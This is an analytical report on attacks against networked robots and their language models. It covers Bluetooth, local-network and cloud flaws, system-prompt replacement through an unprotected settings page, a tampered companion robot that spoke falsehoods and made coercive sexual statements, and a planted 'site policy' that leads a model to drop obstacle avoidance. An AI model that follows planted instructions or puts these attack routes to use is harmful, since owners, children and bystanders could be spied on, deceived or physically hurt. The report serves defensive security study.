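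All three attacks assume the attacker has already joined the robot's network. An earlier advisory, INCIBE's *Multiple vulnerabilities in Ghost Robotics' Vision 60* (2025), describes how an attacker might have done this on version 0.27.2. The app contained the robot's Wi-Fi credentials in encrypted form, along with credentials for logging in to its computer remotely, and researchers found them. Someone with physical access to the robot could also plug their own Wi-Fi access point into one of its network ports, and the robot's router would accept it.

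The 2025 advisory also describes a more serious flaw, with a severity score of 9.2. The link between tablet and robot had neither encryption nor authentication, so an attacker could record genuine traffic, imitate the tablet and send the robot any valid command. The Vision 60 can use this link over a mobile phone network as well as Wi-Fi, and INCIBE rates the flaw as exploitable from beyond the local network. The two advisories cover different versions, so the six flaws may never have all existed together.

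Neither advisory lists a fix or any known attacks. The Modern Robotics & A.I. article of 4 December 2026 still mentioned no fix for the three newer flaws.

Unitree's Go2 had a comparable weakness in its internal message bus. According to GCVE's *CVE-2026-27509* (2026), several firmware versions let anyone on the same network publish a message containing a program, which the robot saved and assigned to a button on its handheld controller. When someone pressed the button, the program ran with root access. The assignment survived a restart, so the attacker could have left long before then.

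In these designs, any device that has joined the network can give the robot orders. INCIBE notes that ROS 2, the software framework on the Vision 60, runs without authentication by default. This is much riskier when a robot creates its own Wi-Fi network in a public place or shares one with office laptops, though it may be acceptable in a lab where every connected computer belongs to the same team.

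Keeping the bus on a cable does not fully protect it. On the G1, an attacker could still reach the bus without the cable, through the unprotected software connecting WebRTC to the bus.

### The maker's cloud

The most thoroughly documented attack through a maker's cloud is on Shark robot vacuums, made by the US company SharkNinja. The vacuums use Amazon Web Services (AWS) for remote control, mapping, scheduling and the phone app, according to CyberInsider's *Millions of Shark robot vacuums vulnerable to remote code execution*. Each vacuum is supposed to collect its commands from what Malwarebytes' *Shark vacuum flaw exposes cameras, home maps and Wi-Fi passwords* (2026) compares to a private inbox in the cloud.

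A Shark vacuum identifies itself to the cloud with a digital certificate. A researcher who uses the name tokay0 took one apart, extracted its certificate and found that it also worked for other people's vacuums. SharkNinja's settings allowed any such certificate to read from and write to the inbox of every Shark vacuum in the same AWS region. AWS has 39 regions, each a separate cluster of data centres.

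The certificate was genuine, and the cloud correctly accepted it as proof of which vacuum was connecting. But the cloud did not check whether that vacuum was allowed to send commands to another. Edwin Shuttleworth of the security company Finite State, quoted in *Security vulnerability found in Shark robot vacuum* (Rogerson, 2026), called this a classic failure to distinguish authentication, which establishes identity, from authorisation, which establishes what that identity may do.

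Tom's Hardware's *Shark robot vacuum flaw lets one stolen certificate run root commands* reports that an attacker could extract the certificate from one vacuum and use it to run commands with root access on another. The attacker had to get hold of the first vacuum but did not have to be near the others. The flaw exposed stored maps of the home, Wi-Fi passwords in readable text and, on models with a camera, live video.

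The researcher tested the attack on only two vacuums, both bought for the purpose, and used the certificate from one to control the other. The much larger numbers in news coverage came from separately monitoring a single AWS region for a day, during which the researcher counted over 1.5 million serial numbers belonging to Shark devices. Roughly 674,000 of the devices sent back a reply associated with the feature that runs commands, according to Modern Robotics & A.I.

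A reply shows that a device was online and probably had the feature, but not that the attack would have worked on it, let alone that anyone had taken it over. Many of the devices were probably vulnerable, since the fault was in the cloud's settings and not in one vacuum. But the researcher demonstrated control of only one target machine, and there is no public evidence that criminals used the flaw.

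The researcher reported the problem to SharkNinja on 1 March 2026, and the company fixed it on 20 July. SharkNinja told Vacuum Wars that it had "completely addressed" the vulnerability (*Shark Robot Vacuum Security Vulnerability Report from Researcher*, 2026). Because the fix was on the cloud side, owners did not have to install anything.

Other makers' clouds have had similar faults. According to IAPP's *Thought for the week*, DJI's servers accepted one Romo vacuum's access token as valid for about 7,000 others. In their 2025 study of the Go2, Huang and colleagues found that a stranger could claim an unregistered robot through Unitree's cloud.

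Unitree said hackers had also taken control of its older Go1 robot dogs. They obtained the management keys for an outside company's cloud service that the Go1 used for remote connections, according to Pandaily's *Unitree Robotics Addresses Robot Security Flaw, Update Imminent* (2025). Unitree said it had discontinued the Go1 and that later models did not use the service.

### Shared credentials

UniPwn was possible partly because different robots accepted the same keys. When every machine has the same secret, someone who buys one and extracts the secret can use it against the rest. Unitree has made this mistake in other parts of its robots.

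Help Net Security's *Humanoid robot found vulnerable to Bluetooth hack, data leaks to China* reports that every G1 encrypts its configuration files with the same 128-bit key, which researchers recovered from the robot's software. A second layer of encryption varies between robots, but it is weak enough for a computer to break by trying every possibility. The files list the robot's services, running programs and network details, so an attacker who reads them learns what could be attacked but does not gain control of the robot.

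Unitree's firmware encryption has a similar flaw, which appeared to affect all of the company's current products in February 2026, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026). At the time, there was no publicly documented way to insert a malicious update without the owner's knowledge.

Being able to read the firmware still helps people look for flaws. Paganini notes that Laflamme's work on the G1 relied partly on other researchers having already broken the firmware's encryption.

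Giving each robot its own key would have made UniPwn much harder, but would not have prevented the cloud attacks. The 2026 attack on the G1 used a key specific to the target robot, which Unitree's server gave to the wrong person. SharkNinja and Unitree could each fix its cloud flaw for every customer at once by adding a check on the server. Replacing a key built into the robots requires new firmware on each one, and robots that stay offline or that an attacker has altered may never receive it.

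## Changing the language model's instructions through an unprotected settings interface

A robot's language model generally gives its system prompt more weight than a user's requests or other text it reads. But the model can't check who wrote the prompt, so if an outsider edits it, the model treats the new version as its operator's instructions.

A jailbreak has to overcome the operator's instructions. When a stranger tells a robot to ignore its rules, the model receives both the rules and the request, and can refuse. RoboPAIR therefore searches for a wording that gets past the refusal. Someone who replaces the system prompt removes the rules, or at least those the maker wrote there. For example, if the old prompt told a toy never to discuss adult topics and the new one doesn't, the model no longer has that instruction.

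An attacker who replaces the prompt does not change the model itself, which keeps any tendency its developer trained into it to refuse certain requests. How much the attacker gains therefore depends on which of the robot's safeguards were only in the prompt.

### The Reachy Mini Lite experiment

Pollen Robotics makes the Reachy Mini Lite, a small talking robot with a camera, microphones, a speaker and motors that move its head. The robot plugs into a PC, and a program on the PC connects it to a language model in the cloud.

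Owners can give the robot different personalities, which are saved profiles consisting mainly of a system prompt. They write and switch profiles on a settings page in a web browser. When an owner applies a profile, the program ends its session with the language model and starts another with the new prompt.

The settings page has no password. *Network-Exposed Configuration Attacks on LLM-Controlled Social Robots* (Akingbola, Ibrahim and colleagues, University of Derby, 2026) reports that a launch option opens the page to every device on the same network. A separate service in the same program controls the robot's hardware and accepts connections only from the PC itself.

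The researchers first tried to manipulate the model through conversation. They wrote eleven prompts by hand to make the model accept a false identity, reveal its system prompt, use tools without permission, drop its safety limits or store false claims about who its operator was. They typed the prompts instead of speaking them, using a modified program with the same model, instructions and tools. By their count, all eleven failed.

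That count slightly overstates how well the model resisted. One prompt got it to accept a false claim that the user was an administrator and save the claim to its memory. The researchers counted this as a failed attack because the model did nothing unauthorised in that session. They report no test of whether the stored claim affected later sessions. They also caution that eleven hand-written prompts can't replace an automated jailbreaking campaign, so the result doesn't show that the model is robust.

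They then used the settings page. One request saved a personality containing their own instructions, and a second applied it. They did this once from the robot's PC, as malicious software or a browser extension might, and once from another device on the same network. Both attempts worked. The two requests together took less than two seconds, and nobody at the robot had to do anything.

The robot replied in French after the attack from the PC and in Spanish after the attack over the network. In the PC test, the new personality also survived a restart of the program, so an attacker would not need to repeat the attack. A spoken jailbreak usually affects one conversation, but a saved system prompt affects everyone who talks to the robot until somebody notices and changes it. The program does not notify the owner of a change.

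A change of language is easy to hear, and it shows that the new instructions reached the model. But any user might have got the same result by asking the robot to speak French. The eleven prompts were mostly requests that the model should refuse, while the instruction given through the settings page was harmless. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether the model would have followed harmful instructions in its system prompt. Putting the eleven failed requests into the system prompt would have made a closer comparison.

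Akingbola and colleagues rate the flaw's severity as medium, at 6.5 out of 10. The attack is easy and lets an outsider rewrite all of the robot's instructions. The score is not higher because the attacker must be on the same network and the researchers did not demonstrate any theft of protected data or interruption of service. Some routers prevent devices on the same Wi-Fi network from contacting each other, which would block the attack over the network. The unmodified home router in the test did not prevent this contact.

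The study also describes more serious possibilities. An attacker might use the robot's camera and microphone to spy on a household, or instruct a robot in a care home to talk a resident into doing something. The researchers did not test either, or any misuse of the motors. They tested one robot with one version of its software on one Windows PC. Their findings may not apply to the full Reachy Mini, which has its own computer.

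They reported the flaw privately to Pollen Robotics before submitting the study. They don't mention a fix, and say the file containing the flaw is still in the company's current code.

### A malicious web page and the robot's memory

An attacker who is not on the network can still carry out half of the attack. A browser on the owner's network can reach the settings page, so a website open in that browser can try to send requests to it, a technique called cross-site request forgery. Akingbola and colleagues built a web page that saved a new personality on the PC just by being opened.

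The web page could not apply the personality, because browsers block that type of request unless the receiving program allows it. The planted instructions would stay unused until someone applied them, and the researchers had no evidence that this would happen in ordinary use. They did not test a known technique that might get around the browser's block. They scored this flaw separately, also at 6.5. Here the attacker can be anywhere on the internet, but someone on the robot's network has to open the page.

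The robot's memory had a related weakness. The language model has a tool for remembering facts, and the only protection against saving sensitive data was an instruction in the tool's description, which the model might or might not follow. The researchers bypassed the model and called the storage function directly with a Wi-Fi password, a home address, a health diagnosis and part of a payment card number. The function stored all four, and the researchers could read them back.

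Akingbola and colleagues' experiment doesn't establish their claim that the settings-page attack creates the conditions for bypassing the model in this way. They called the storage function from code on the PC, and the settings page doesn't let a stranger run code there. A stranger could perhaps get a similar result by writing a system prompt that tells the model to save whatever it hears. A saved personality also includes a list of tools, so an attacker might also be able to change which functions the robot uses. The study tested neither possibility.

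### Developer tools in consumer products

Akingbola and colleagues blame a "deployment gap" between the people who build a robot's software and the people who use it. A developer working on a prototype wants a settings page that any computer in the lab can open without a login, which is reasonable when everyone on the network is a colleague. The company then sells the robot without a security review, with the page still unprotected. The buyer's network may include household guests, students or visitors to a care home, any of whom could change the instructions of a robot that people trust.

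Other connected devices had this problem before robots used language models. The study cites earlier research that found ROS services open to outsiders without a login. It also cites Mirai, malware that took over large numbers of poorly protected household devices.

The researchers searched the code-sharing site GitHub to find out whether other robot developers leave out logins. They looked for projects that combined robots and language models with Gradio, FastAPI or Streamlit, three frameworks for quickly building web pages and services. Of the 59 projects they examined, 12 were genuine applications, and one of those had since gone offline. Ten of the remaining 11 had functions that changed something on the robot or its server without requiring a login. One of the ten drove motors over Bluetooth, and another could shut down a receptionist robot. The eleventh, a Streamlit application, was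 exposed by the framework's default settings.

This is good evidence that developers who use these frameworks often leave out authentication, but the sample is small and consists of hobbyist and student projects. A student whose robot never leaves a desk may have little reason to add a login. Akingbola and colleagues say their figures do not measure how many commercial robots are vulnerable.

Some evidence about commercial products comes from the Mozilla Foundation (2025), which commissioned the security company 7ASecurity to test ten popular internet-connected toys. The testers found widespread weaknesses, and the foundation warned that outsiders could misuse many such toys to spy on families or manipulate what children hear and see. The Derby researchers fear similar consequences, but the toys' weaknesses may not have come from leftover developer tools.

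The Reachy Mini Lite is an imperfect example of the deployment gap. Gradio and FastAPI accept connections only from the same computer by default, but Pollen's launch option changed that setting. The study calls this an isolated oversight in one place, but elsewhere attributes the vulnerability to a structural pattern rather than an error specific to Pollen. The survey supports the structural explanation for the missing logins, but does not show how many of the projects were also open to the network.

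It is also unclear how widely the Reachy Mini is used by people who aren't developers. Geerling (2026), in *Testing Reachy Mini*, had to assemble the full version, and found that reproducing a demonstration from the chipmaker Nvidia's keynote was not the "utterly trivial" task that Nvidia's chief executive had described. Buyers may be more like the robot's developers than like the care-home staff in the study's examples.

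### Eiliko

Eiliko is much more clearly a consumer product. It is a small companion robot from Energize Lab that chats with its owner over Wi-Fi, and it went into mass production after a Kickstarter campaign, according to Notebookcheck's *Energize Lab confirms Eiliko has entered mass production*.

In October 2026 The Verge published an investigation of Eiliko based on the work of Sammy Azdoufal, a software engineer. Azdoufal had earlier discovered the flaw in DJI's cloud for Romo vacuums, according to Fortune (2026). Eiliko's weaknesses were in the maker's cloud, so Azdoufal did not need to be on the robot's network.

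TechSpot's *Eiliko robot maker Energize Lab left its entire fleet of 68,000 robots* (2026) recounts The Verge's findings that Azdoufal could read 13 million conversations from about 68,000 robots, apparently all those in active use. The data included more than 31,000 profiles of children.

The cloud service had also drawn conclusions about its users from what they said. One record described a woman who had difficulty trusting family members and felt isolated. An attacker who can read such a profile and control what the robot says could tailor manipulation to that person.

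A reporter from The Verge bought an Eiliko and talked to it for ten minutes. The reporter asked whether it shared what it heard, and the robot replied that it would keep the reporter's secrets. Azdoufal had a complete transcript of the conversation within minutes.

Azdoufal then altered the robot's memory and the way its language model responded. *Ta zabawka może szpiegować wasze dzieci. Słodki robot nie dba o prywatność* (Bliźniuk, 2026) reports that an outsider could edit the instructions sent to the model. This attack is therefore similar to the one on the Reachy Mini Lite. The robot began calling the reporter Martha and falsely said that the reporter's parents had died in a car crash. It also said that the Earth is flat, and when the reporter mentioned a teacher who disagreed, it replied that the teacher was wrong and that it had checked for itself.

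Some of Eiliko's safeguards still worked. The robot advised the reporter against getting into a stranger's car, and when asked whether vaccines cause autism, it said it was still learning about the topic. But in a later test, after Azdoufal asked the reporter to reconnect the robot to the internet, the robot gave sexually explicit and coercive commands.

Azdoufal said that an attacker could change all of Energize Lab's robots in this way at once. Azdoufal could reach data from 68,000 robots, but the reported demonstration changed only the reporter's robot. If the claim is correct, an attacker could reach far more people this way than through an open settings page on a home network.

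Bliźniuk says that Azdoufal and the journalists emailed more than ten addresses and contacted Energize Lab employees on LinkedIn, but got no response from the company. Neither Bliźniuk nor TechSpot reports a fix.

### What safety training can still prevent

Akingbola and colleagues argue that a model's ability to resist attacks in conversation is irrelevant when an attacker can change its instructions. This is true of the change itself, because the settings program stores the new prompt before the model sees it. Safety training could not have stopped the Derby researchers from changing the prompt.

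The model may not obey everything in the new prompt. Eiliko warned the reporter about the stranger's car even though Azdoufal had tampered with its memory and responses. This suggests that safety training can offer some protection even when an outsider controls the instructions.

Still, Eiliko's warning may have had little to do with the model's training. Neither TechSpot nor Bliźniuk explains whether Azdoufal replaced all or only part of the system prompt, so some of Energize Lab's rules may have remained. The altered instructions may also have been unrelated to strangers or vaccines. The answer about vaccines reads like a stock reply from a topic filter, which would be a separate safeguard. Whatever the safeguards were, they did not prevent the sexual commands in the later test.

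Safeguards in toys can also fail without tampering. Daily Voice's *AI Toys Talk About Sexual Topics, Finding Knives In Holiday Safety Tests* (2026) describes how the US PIRG Education Fund, a consumer group, tested seven chatbot toys. Two of them gave sexually explicit answers and told testers where to find dangerous objects, and their filters became less reliable as conversations went on. One of the two, a stuffed panda, listed ten places to look for knives. Filters this weak would do little to stop an attacker who changed the toy's instructions.

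Training alone would probably offer little protection in robots with arms too. The models that Sun, Leet and colleagues used to control such robots refused only a minority of hazardous tasks, even though nobody had tampered with their system prompts.

Safety training is most useful when an instruction is recognisably harmful, but many instructions that would help an intruder look harmless. A legitimate operator might want a robot to speak Spanish, remember visitors' names or ask when someone will be home. The text of such an instruction may not show that it came from an intruder, and without that information the model has no reason to refuse it. An attacker could also describe a false situation in which a harmful act seems sensible, much as the misleading road signs in CHAI made a dangerous movement look safe.

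A separate program that checks the model's output could catch some of what the model misses. Akingbola and colleagues point out that such a program may have the same weakness if it relies on the system prompt, because an attacker who edits the prompt also changes the standard the program checks against. They did not test such a program. A program that kept its own rules where the settings page couldn't change them would not depend on the prompt in this way.

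## How much network access adds to the attack surface

Network access lets an attacker control a robot from further away, and often several robots at once. The attacker also may not need to get a harmful request past the language model. The table compares a jailbreak delivered in person with an attack on the control plane, the services owners and makers use to manage the robot.

| | Physical-access jailbreak | Control-plane attack |
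|---|---|---|
| Distance | Within earshot, or close enough to put a sign in the camera's view | Within Bluetooth range, on the same local network, or anywhere if the maker's cloud has a flaw |
| Robots reachable | Usually one, or the few that can hear or see the attacker's input | All vulnerable robots in radio range or on the network, and possibly a maker's whole fleet through the cloud |
| Model's cooperation | Needed, because the model has to produce a plan the robot can run | Not needed |
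| Persistence after restart | Usually none, unless the robot saves the input to its memory | Often, because the attacker can install a program or save new settings |
| Visibility to bystanders | People can hear speech and see signs | Nothing to notice until the robot behaves strangely |
| Who can repair it | The model's developer, through training, and the robot's maker, by limiting or checking actions | The maker, through firmware or the cloud, and sometimes the owner, through network settings |

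Most of these typical cases have exceptions. For example, a visible attack may still look innocent. iThome's *【臺灣資安大會直擊】當Physical AI走進現實，一張傳單就可讓機器人出拳攻擊* (2026) describes a demonstration by the security company VicOne at a conference in Taiwan. VicOne's researchers had trained a robot dog to make a heart gesture when it saw a picture of a smiling woman and to take up a fighting pose when it saw a boxer. They then held an ordinary-looking conference flyer in front of the woman's picture. The flyer had words about combat in large bold type, and the robot switched to punching.

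Nagaraja and colleagues point out that a network attacker can also alter the robot's status messages to make unsafe behaviour look normal on the operator's screen. People in the room would still see the robot move, but an operator elsewhere might not know anything was wrong. The design they analysed also keeps no tamper-evident logs, so after an accident investigators might be unable to tell whether an operator's order, the model's plan, a false sensor reading or an intruder had caused it.

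Owners can do little about some of these flaws because the robot's maker usually runs the cloud services and update channels. Computer Weekly's *Why embodied AI security extends beyond the robot* (2026) predicts that attackers will target both, along with login credentials.

### What a database of robot flaws can show

On 2 December 2026, the Robotic Hacking Community, which has ties to the hacker conference DEF CON, opened a public database of known flaws in robots, drones and the AI software they depend on. Modern Robotics & A.I. reported the main figures from the group's first analysis, which used data up to 16 November.

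| Finding | Records | Share |
|---|---|---|
| An attacker can exploit the flaw over a network or from nearby | 897 of 1,134 | 79.1% |
| An attacker has to touch the hardware | 8 of 1,134 | 0.7% |
| Robot flaws exploitable over a network with no login and no action by the user | 167 of 255 | 65.5% |
| Robot flaws with confirmed evidence of a fix | 127 of 255 | 49.8% |
| Robot flaws that could seriously affect physical safety, in the group's judgement | 81 of 255 | 31.8% |

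That leaves 229 of the 1,134 records. Most of them probably describe vulnerabilities that require local access, as defined in the CVSS severity scale, such as a program already running on the device.

The 79.1% figure is weaker evidence about robots than it seems. If the 255 robot records are part of the 1,134, they can account for at most 255 of the 897 flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network or from nearby. At least 642 of the 897 (72%) must then concern something else, probably AI software in many cases. Such software often runs on a server that takes requests over a network, so attackers can often reach it that way.

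The robot records are better evidence. At least 65.5% of them describe flaws that an attacker can exploit over a network, and the true share may be higher because this figure leaves out flaws that require a login or a user's mistake. So most known robot flaws don't require touching the robot, and this conclusion doesn't depend on the AI software.

However, the database doesn't show how many robots are exposed, because it counts each flaw once, whether the flaw affects a single laboratory prototype or every vacuum cleaner a company has sold. The counts also depend on what researchers choose to examine. They can test a network service with a laptop, but taking a robot apart is slow and may damage an expensive machine, so flaws that require physical access may be under-reported.

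The figure for fixes has a similar problem. The other 128 robot records have no confirmed fix, but some of those flaws may have been fixed anyway. Public records can lag behind repairs, as they may have done with Unitree's G1. Still, the group found confirmed fixes for 90% of flaws in AI software, and slow record-keeping seems unlikely to explain all of the difference between robots and AI software.

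VicOne helped build the database and has a commercial interest in robot security. Its *As Robots Move Into Critical Missions* calls the Robotic Hacking Community a "vendor-neutral program" that the company supports. But according to the community's event listing on CTFtime, a site for hacking competitions, the researchers behind VicOne's robot laboratory organise the community's "village", a hands-on hacking event. VicOne's involvement matters most for the figure on physical safety, which is based on the group's judgement, not on demonstrated attacks.

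None of these figures separates jailbreaks from other flaws, so they can't show whether the network or the language model is the easier way in for an attacker.

### Robots that answer from the open internet

Researchers can count some exposed robots by sending a message to every public internet address and seeing what answers. DeMarinis, Tellex and colleagues (2018) did this in *Scanning the Internet for ROS* for the first version of the Robot Operating System (ROS), in which a central program called the master keeps track of all the others and trusts anything that connects to it. The researchers probed about 3.7 billion addresses, checked which replies came from a ROS master, and asked each master for the names of its data channels. They did not open the channels or send any movement commands without permission.

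Three scans between December 2017 and January 2018 found 144, 122 and 102 systems running ROS. Only 19, 13 and 12 looked like complete robots, with both sensors and moving parts and no sign of a simulator. Over 70% of the systems were on university or research institution networks. Two robots belonged to the researchers' own group, which had not meant to put either online.

With the owner's consent, DeMarinis and colleagues then connected over the internet to a robot at a US university, viewed its camera feed and moved it. This confirmed that an exposed master could give a stranger control of a real robot.

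Many of the robots were online for only hours or days at a time, but that may not protect them. A scan of the whole internet can take less than five minutes, according to *Aztarna, a footprinting tool for robots* (2018), which reports two further scans of this kind.

Chen, Der and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding the Internet-Wide Vulnerability Landscape for ROS-based Robotic Vehicles*, ran three similar scans between September and November 2023. They found an average of 194 systems per scan, including 57 cleaning robots, 10 autonomous vehicles and 8 drones. The cleaning robots account for most of the increase since 2018. Without them, the scans found 131 to 146 systems, close to the earlier totals. The share on research networks had fallen to about 35%, so more of the exposed robots were probably in homes and businesses.

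Chen and colleagues also set up decoy ROS systems to see who would try to connect. Some visitors were looking specifically for ROS, but none of those appeared malicious. The scans show that strangers could have reached these robots in 2023, but not that anyone was attacking them.

The 2023 scans seem to be the latest public count of exposed robots, and they covered only the older version of ROS. Newer robots often use ROS 2 and its messaging standard, DDS. *Offensive Robot Cybersecurity* (2025) reports that a large scan found many DDS services open to the internet, some with known flaws. These services were spread across various industries, so not all of them belonged to robots.

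More recent figures cover industrial control equipment, which runs machinery in places such as factories and waterworks. Censys' *2026 State of the Internet* (2026) counts roughly 134,000 such systems exposed to the internet, about 70% of them on consumer and mobile networks. On a mobile network, the public registration often names the phone company instead of the equipment's owner, so a researcher who finds an exposed device may not know whom to warn. Although the Censys figure is not a count of robots, the same would be true of a robot with a mobile connection.

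Any count of exposed devices depends heavily on the search method. Flare's *427 or 4 Devices?* compares two ways of searching for the same type of industrial device in Britain, one based on how a device communicates and the other on what it reports about itself. The results differed by a factor of about a hundred, because a device can answer a probe correctly without identifying itself.

Internet scans also miss most robots that connect through a maker's cloud, because these robots open the connection themselves and may never respond to unsolicited probes. The researcher who studied Shark vacuums received replies from about 674,000 devices through one region of the company's cloud, over 3,000 times the number of ROS systems found in an average 2023 scan. The comparison is rough, but a robot with a language model in the cloud is more like a Shark vacuum than a laboratory robot with an open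 ROS master, so a low scan count is weak evidence that few such robots are exposed.

### Six places where outside data gets in

Nagaraja and colleagues mapped where an attacker's input could enter one example system, which consists of a ground robot, a nearby server that coordinates it and a language model in the cloud. They drew one trust boundary around the server and another around the robot, and found six places where data crosses a boundary. The last column of the table is an inference from the attacks they describe.

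| Crossing | What passes through | Example of an attack | Can the attacker be far away? |
|---|---|---|---|
| User and server | Orders and status reports | Using a stolen login to give a harmful order | Yes, if the login page is online |
| Server and cloud model | Prompts and plans | Replacing a safe plan on its way back | Yes, from a point along the connection |
| External camera and server | Video of the workspace | Substituting a false video feed, or holding up a misleading sign | Yes for the feed, no for the sign |
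| Outside services and the planning system | Maps, weather and other information | Planting instructions in a service's answer | Yes |
| Server and robot | Commands and sensor readings, sent by radio | Changing a command or repeating an old one | Only through a device in radio range |
| Robot and surroundings | Movement and what the sensors detect | Putting up a deceptive sign | No |

Under the right conditions, an attacker could use four of the six crossings from a distance. Removing the network connections would close some of them. Nagaraja and colleagues note that running the language model on the robot itself would eliminate network attacks on its prompts, although all the processing would then depend on one small computer. The robot would still be vulnerable to signs and to anyone allowed to give it orders.

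The crossings also make it hard to treat network security and jailbreaks as separate problems. An intruder on the radio link between the server and the robot could change a command, which is a conventional network attack. The same link carries camera data back to the server, so the language model could also receive hidden instructions from a sign that the camera records.

One of the three attack chains they trace begins at an outside service and never requires the attacker to approach the robot:

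1. The attacker takes over a service that the model consults, such as a knowledge base, and adds an entry saying that a new site policy has suspended obstacle avoidance in a certain zone.
2. The robot's operator gives an ordinary order, and the server sends it to the cloud model along with a description of the scene.
3. While planning, the model looks something up in the knowledge base and receives the false policy.
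4. The model accepts the policy and returns a plan that ignores obstacles.
5. The server matches the plan to the robot's skills and sends the commands by radio, and the robot carries them out.

The lookup happens between the model's provider and the outside service, so the server has no record of it and can't check what the model read. If the false policy is saved in the server's session memory, it can affect later plans even after the attacker loses access to the knowledge base.

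An attacker can launch this chain remotely, like other network attacks, but as with a jailbreak, it works only if the model follows the false policy. Nagaraja and colleagues did not test any of their chains on a physical robot. They based this one on earlier research into prompt injection in ordinary software. In Sun and Zhang's experiments with planted emails, a similar route worked on a simulated robot arm. The threat model identifies where an attack could enter, but not how likely it is to succeed.

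### An example with ten robots

The set of possible attackers depends on the route they use to reach a robot. As an invented example, suppose a university laboratory has ten robots of the same model, five in each of two rooms. Eight people work in the laboratory, and about 60, including those eight, work within Bluetooth range. The robots share a Wi-Fi network with 300 other devices, and two staff members are registered as their owners.

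| Route | Who could try | Robots in reach | What else the attacker needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voice | The 8 staff and any visitors | 5 at a time | A request the model will carry out |
| Bluetooth | About 60 people, plus passers-by | Up to 10, depending on position | A flaw in the setup channel |
| Local network | Anyone controlling one of the 300 devices | 10 | A service that requires no login, or a stolen password |
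| Maker's cloud | The 2 owners, or anyone online if the cloud doesn't check ownership | 10, and perhaps other customers' robots | A flaw in the cloud, or an owner's login |

On these assumptions, Bluetooth increases the number of potential attackers from 8 to about 60, and the local network increases it further. The number who could attack through the cloud varies most, from fewer people than can enter the laboratory if the cloud's checks work to everyone on the internet if they fail.

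The people in the table could attempt an attack but might not succeed, and the network routes depend on flaws that can be fixed. If the maker fixed the Bluetooth flaw, put a login on every local service and fixed the flaws in its cloud service, network access would add very little risk beyond that of stolen passwords. The robots would still listen to anyone in the room, because they are designed to. The risk added by network access can therefore change from month to month, while the exposure to spoken jailbreaks stays roughly the same until the model or the robot's safeguards improve.

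### How much protection nearness gives

Many of the known attacks still require a device near the robot. For example, one of the two takeovers of the G1 EDU reported by The Hacker News starts over Bluetooth. An attacker in another country can't send the robot a Bluetooth message directly, and an attacker sitting outside the laboratory with a laptop risks being noticed, as would someone who walks in and talks to the robot.

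Even a device on the same Wi-Fi network as a robot may be unable to reach it. Akingbola and colleagues say that many home access points and most business and guest networks use client isolation, which stops wireless devices from contacting each other. In the example, this could prevent most of the 300 devices from reaching the robots. But client isolation isn't reliably switched on by default, and a laboratory that controls its robots from its own computers over Wi-Fi would have to allow those connections.

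Robot makers use a similar argument. In May 2026 Universal Robots, which makes industrial robot arms, published an advisory about a flaw in its control software, rated 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The company had released a fix. It said its robots are not designed to be directly accessible from the internet, and that corporate firewalls typically prevent such access. The attack also works only if the owner has enabled a particular service.

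Owners do not always use robots as their makers intended. DeMarinis and colleagues cite an older survey in which 30% of experts in industry and universities had robots accessible from the internet. The Universal Robots advisory also warns that robots reachable from a local network may be vulnerable to attacks from that network.

A firewall doesn't help much if an attacker already controls a computer behind it. TechRadar's *'Security of your network is essential to security of your robot'* warns that on a poorly divided network, an attacker could use a compromised workstation to take over nearby Universal Robots arms. The attacker can control the workstation from anywhere.

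The same applies to robots with language models. An infected laptop in the laboratory can reach the robots over the local network and, if it has Bluetooth, over Bluetooth too. Client isolation doesn't block Bluetooth messages, because they don't pass through the Wi-Fi access point. Isolation also doesn't help when the infected computer is the one that runs the robot, as in the attack on the Reachy Mini Lite from its own PC.

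An infected laptop could in principle also play a spoken jailbreak through its speakers. That would weaken the main protection against physical-access jailbreaks, although anyone in the room would hear it.

Moving the robots to a small, separate network still reduces the risk, although an outsider could reach that network too. Suppose each computer has a 2% chance of being compromised in a given year, and that these chances are independent. With 300 computers on the robots' network, at least one compromise is almost certain (99.8%). If the laboratory moves the robots to a separate network with only 12 computers, the chance falls to about 22%. The 2% is an assumption, and real compromises are not independent, because one infected computer often leads to others.

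The need for a nearby computer does more to limit the scale of an attack. An attacker who wanted to control robots in a hundred laboratories this way would normally need a compromised computer near each group, switched on and able to connect to the robots. A flaw in the manufacturer's cloud service, like the one in Shark's, could give access to all the robots without a nearby computer.

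## AI agents that find and exploit flaws in robots

An AI agent looks for security flaws in much the same way as a human tester. It first lists the robot's services that respond over Bluetooth, the local network or the internet. From the responses it forms a hypothesis, for example that one service doesn't check who is sending it commands. The agent tests this with a small request, such as asking for the software version without identifying itself. If the robot answers, the agent can try a more important request. If the robot refuses, the error message may still show what software it runs, and the agent forms another hypothesis.

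Ordinary programs do the scanning, decoding and sending. The model reads their output and can use it in later steps, so it can use a password found in the first hour to open a server discovered in the third. People can approve every step, intervene occasionally, or set a goal and leave the agent to work alone. Reports of AI hacking are hard to judge without knowing how much people were involved.

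### Why robots were hard to attack

Breaking into a robot used to take a mix of knowledge that few people have. The attacker might have to understand ROS, the manufacturer's Bluetooth protocol, the motor controllers' firmware, the phone app and the cloud service. A tester also has to buy the robot and perhaps take it apart, whereas much of the software that runs websites is free to download.

This protection is security through obscurity. The flaws remain, but fewer people are likely to find them, so the protection weakens as soon as flaws become easier to find.

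In *Cybersecurity AI* (March 2026), Mayoral-Vilches, Ayucar-Carbajo and colleagues argue that anyone with access to the best AI tools can now find and exploit flaws in robots, which once required specialists. Their study used CAI, an open-source agent made by the Spanish robot security company Alias Robotics, where most of the researchers work.

### A lawnmower, an exoskeleton and a window cleaner

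The researchers used CAI on three consumer robots and reported 38 flaws. They rated 30 of these as critical or high in severity.

| Robot | Flaws | Critical or high | What the tests confirmed | What they did not show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hookii Neomow, a lawnmower | 9 | 8 | Root access without a login, and the ability to send commands to 267 mowers | Another owner's mower moving |
| Hypershell X, a motorised frame that helps people walk | 12 | 12 | Bluetooth connections from any nearby device, and access to owners' details in the cloud | Harm to someone wearing it |
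| HOBOT S7 Pro, a window cleaner | 17 | 10 | 16 Bluetooth commands, including movement and factory reset | The robot falling off a window |

On the lawnmower, CAI found a debugging service that gave root access to anyone on the local network. The robot's files contained a login for the server that passes messages between Hookii and its mowers, and every Hookii mower used the same login. The server's management page still had its default administrator password. The agent used that page to list 267 connected mowers and confirm that it could send commands to any of them. Someone who owned one mower could therefore reach the rest, as with the Shark vacuums.

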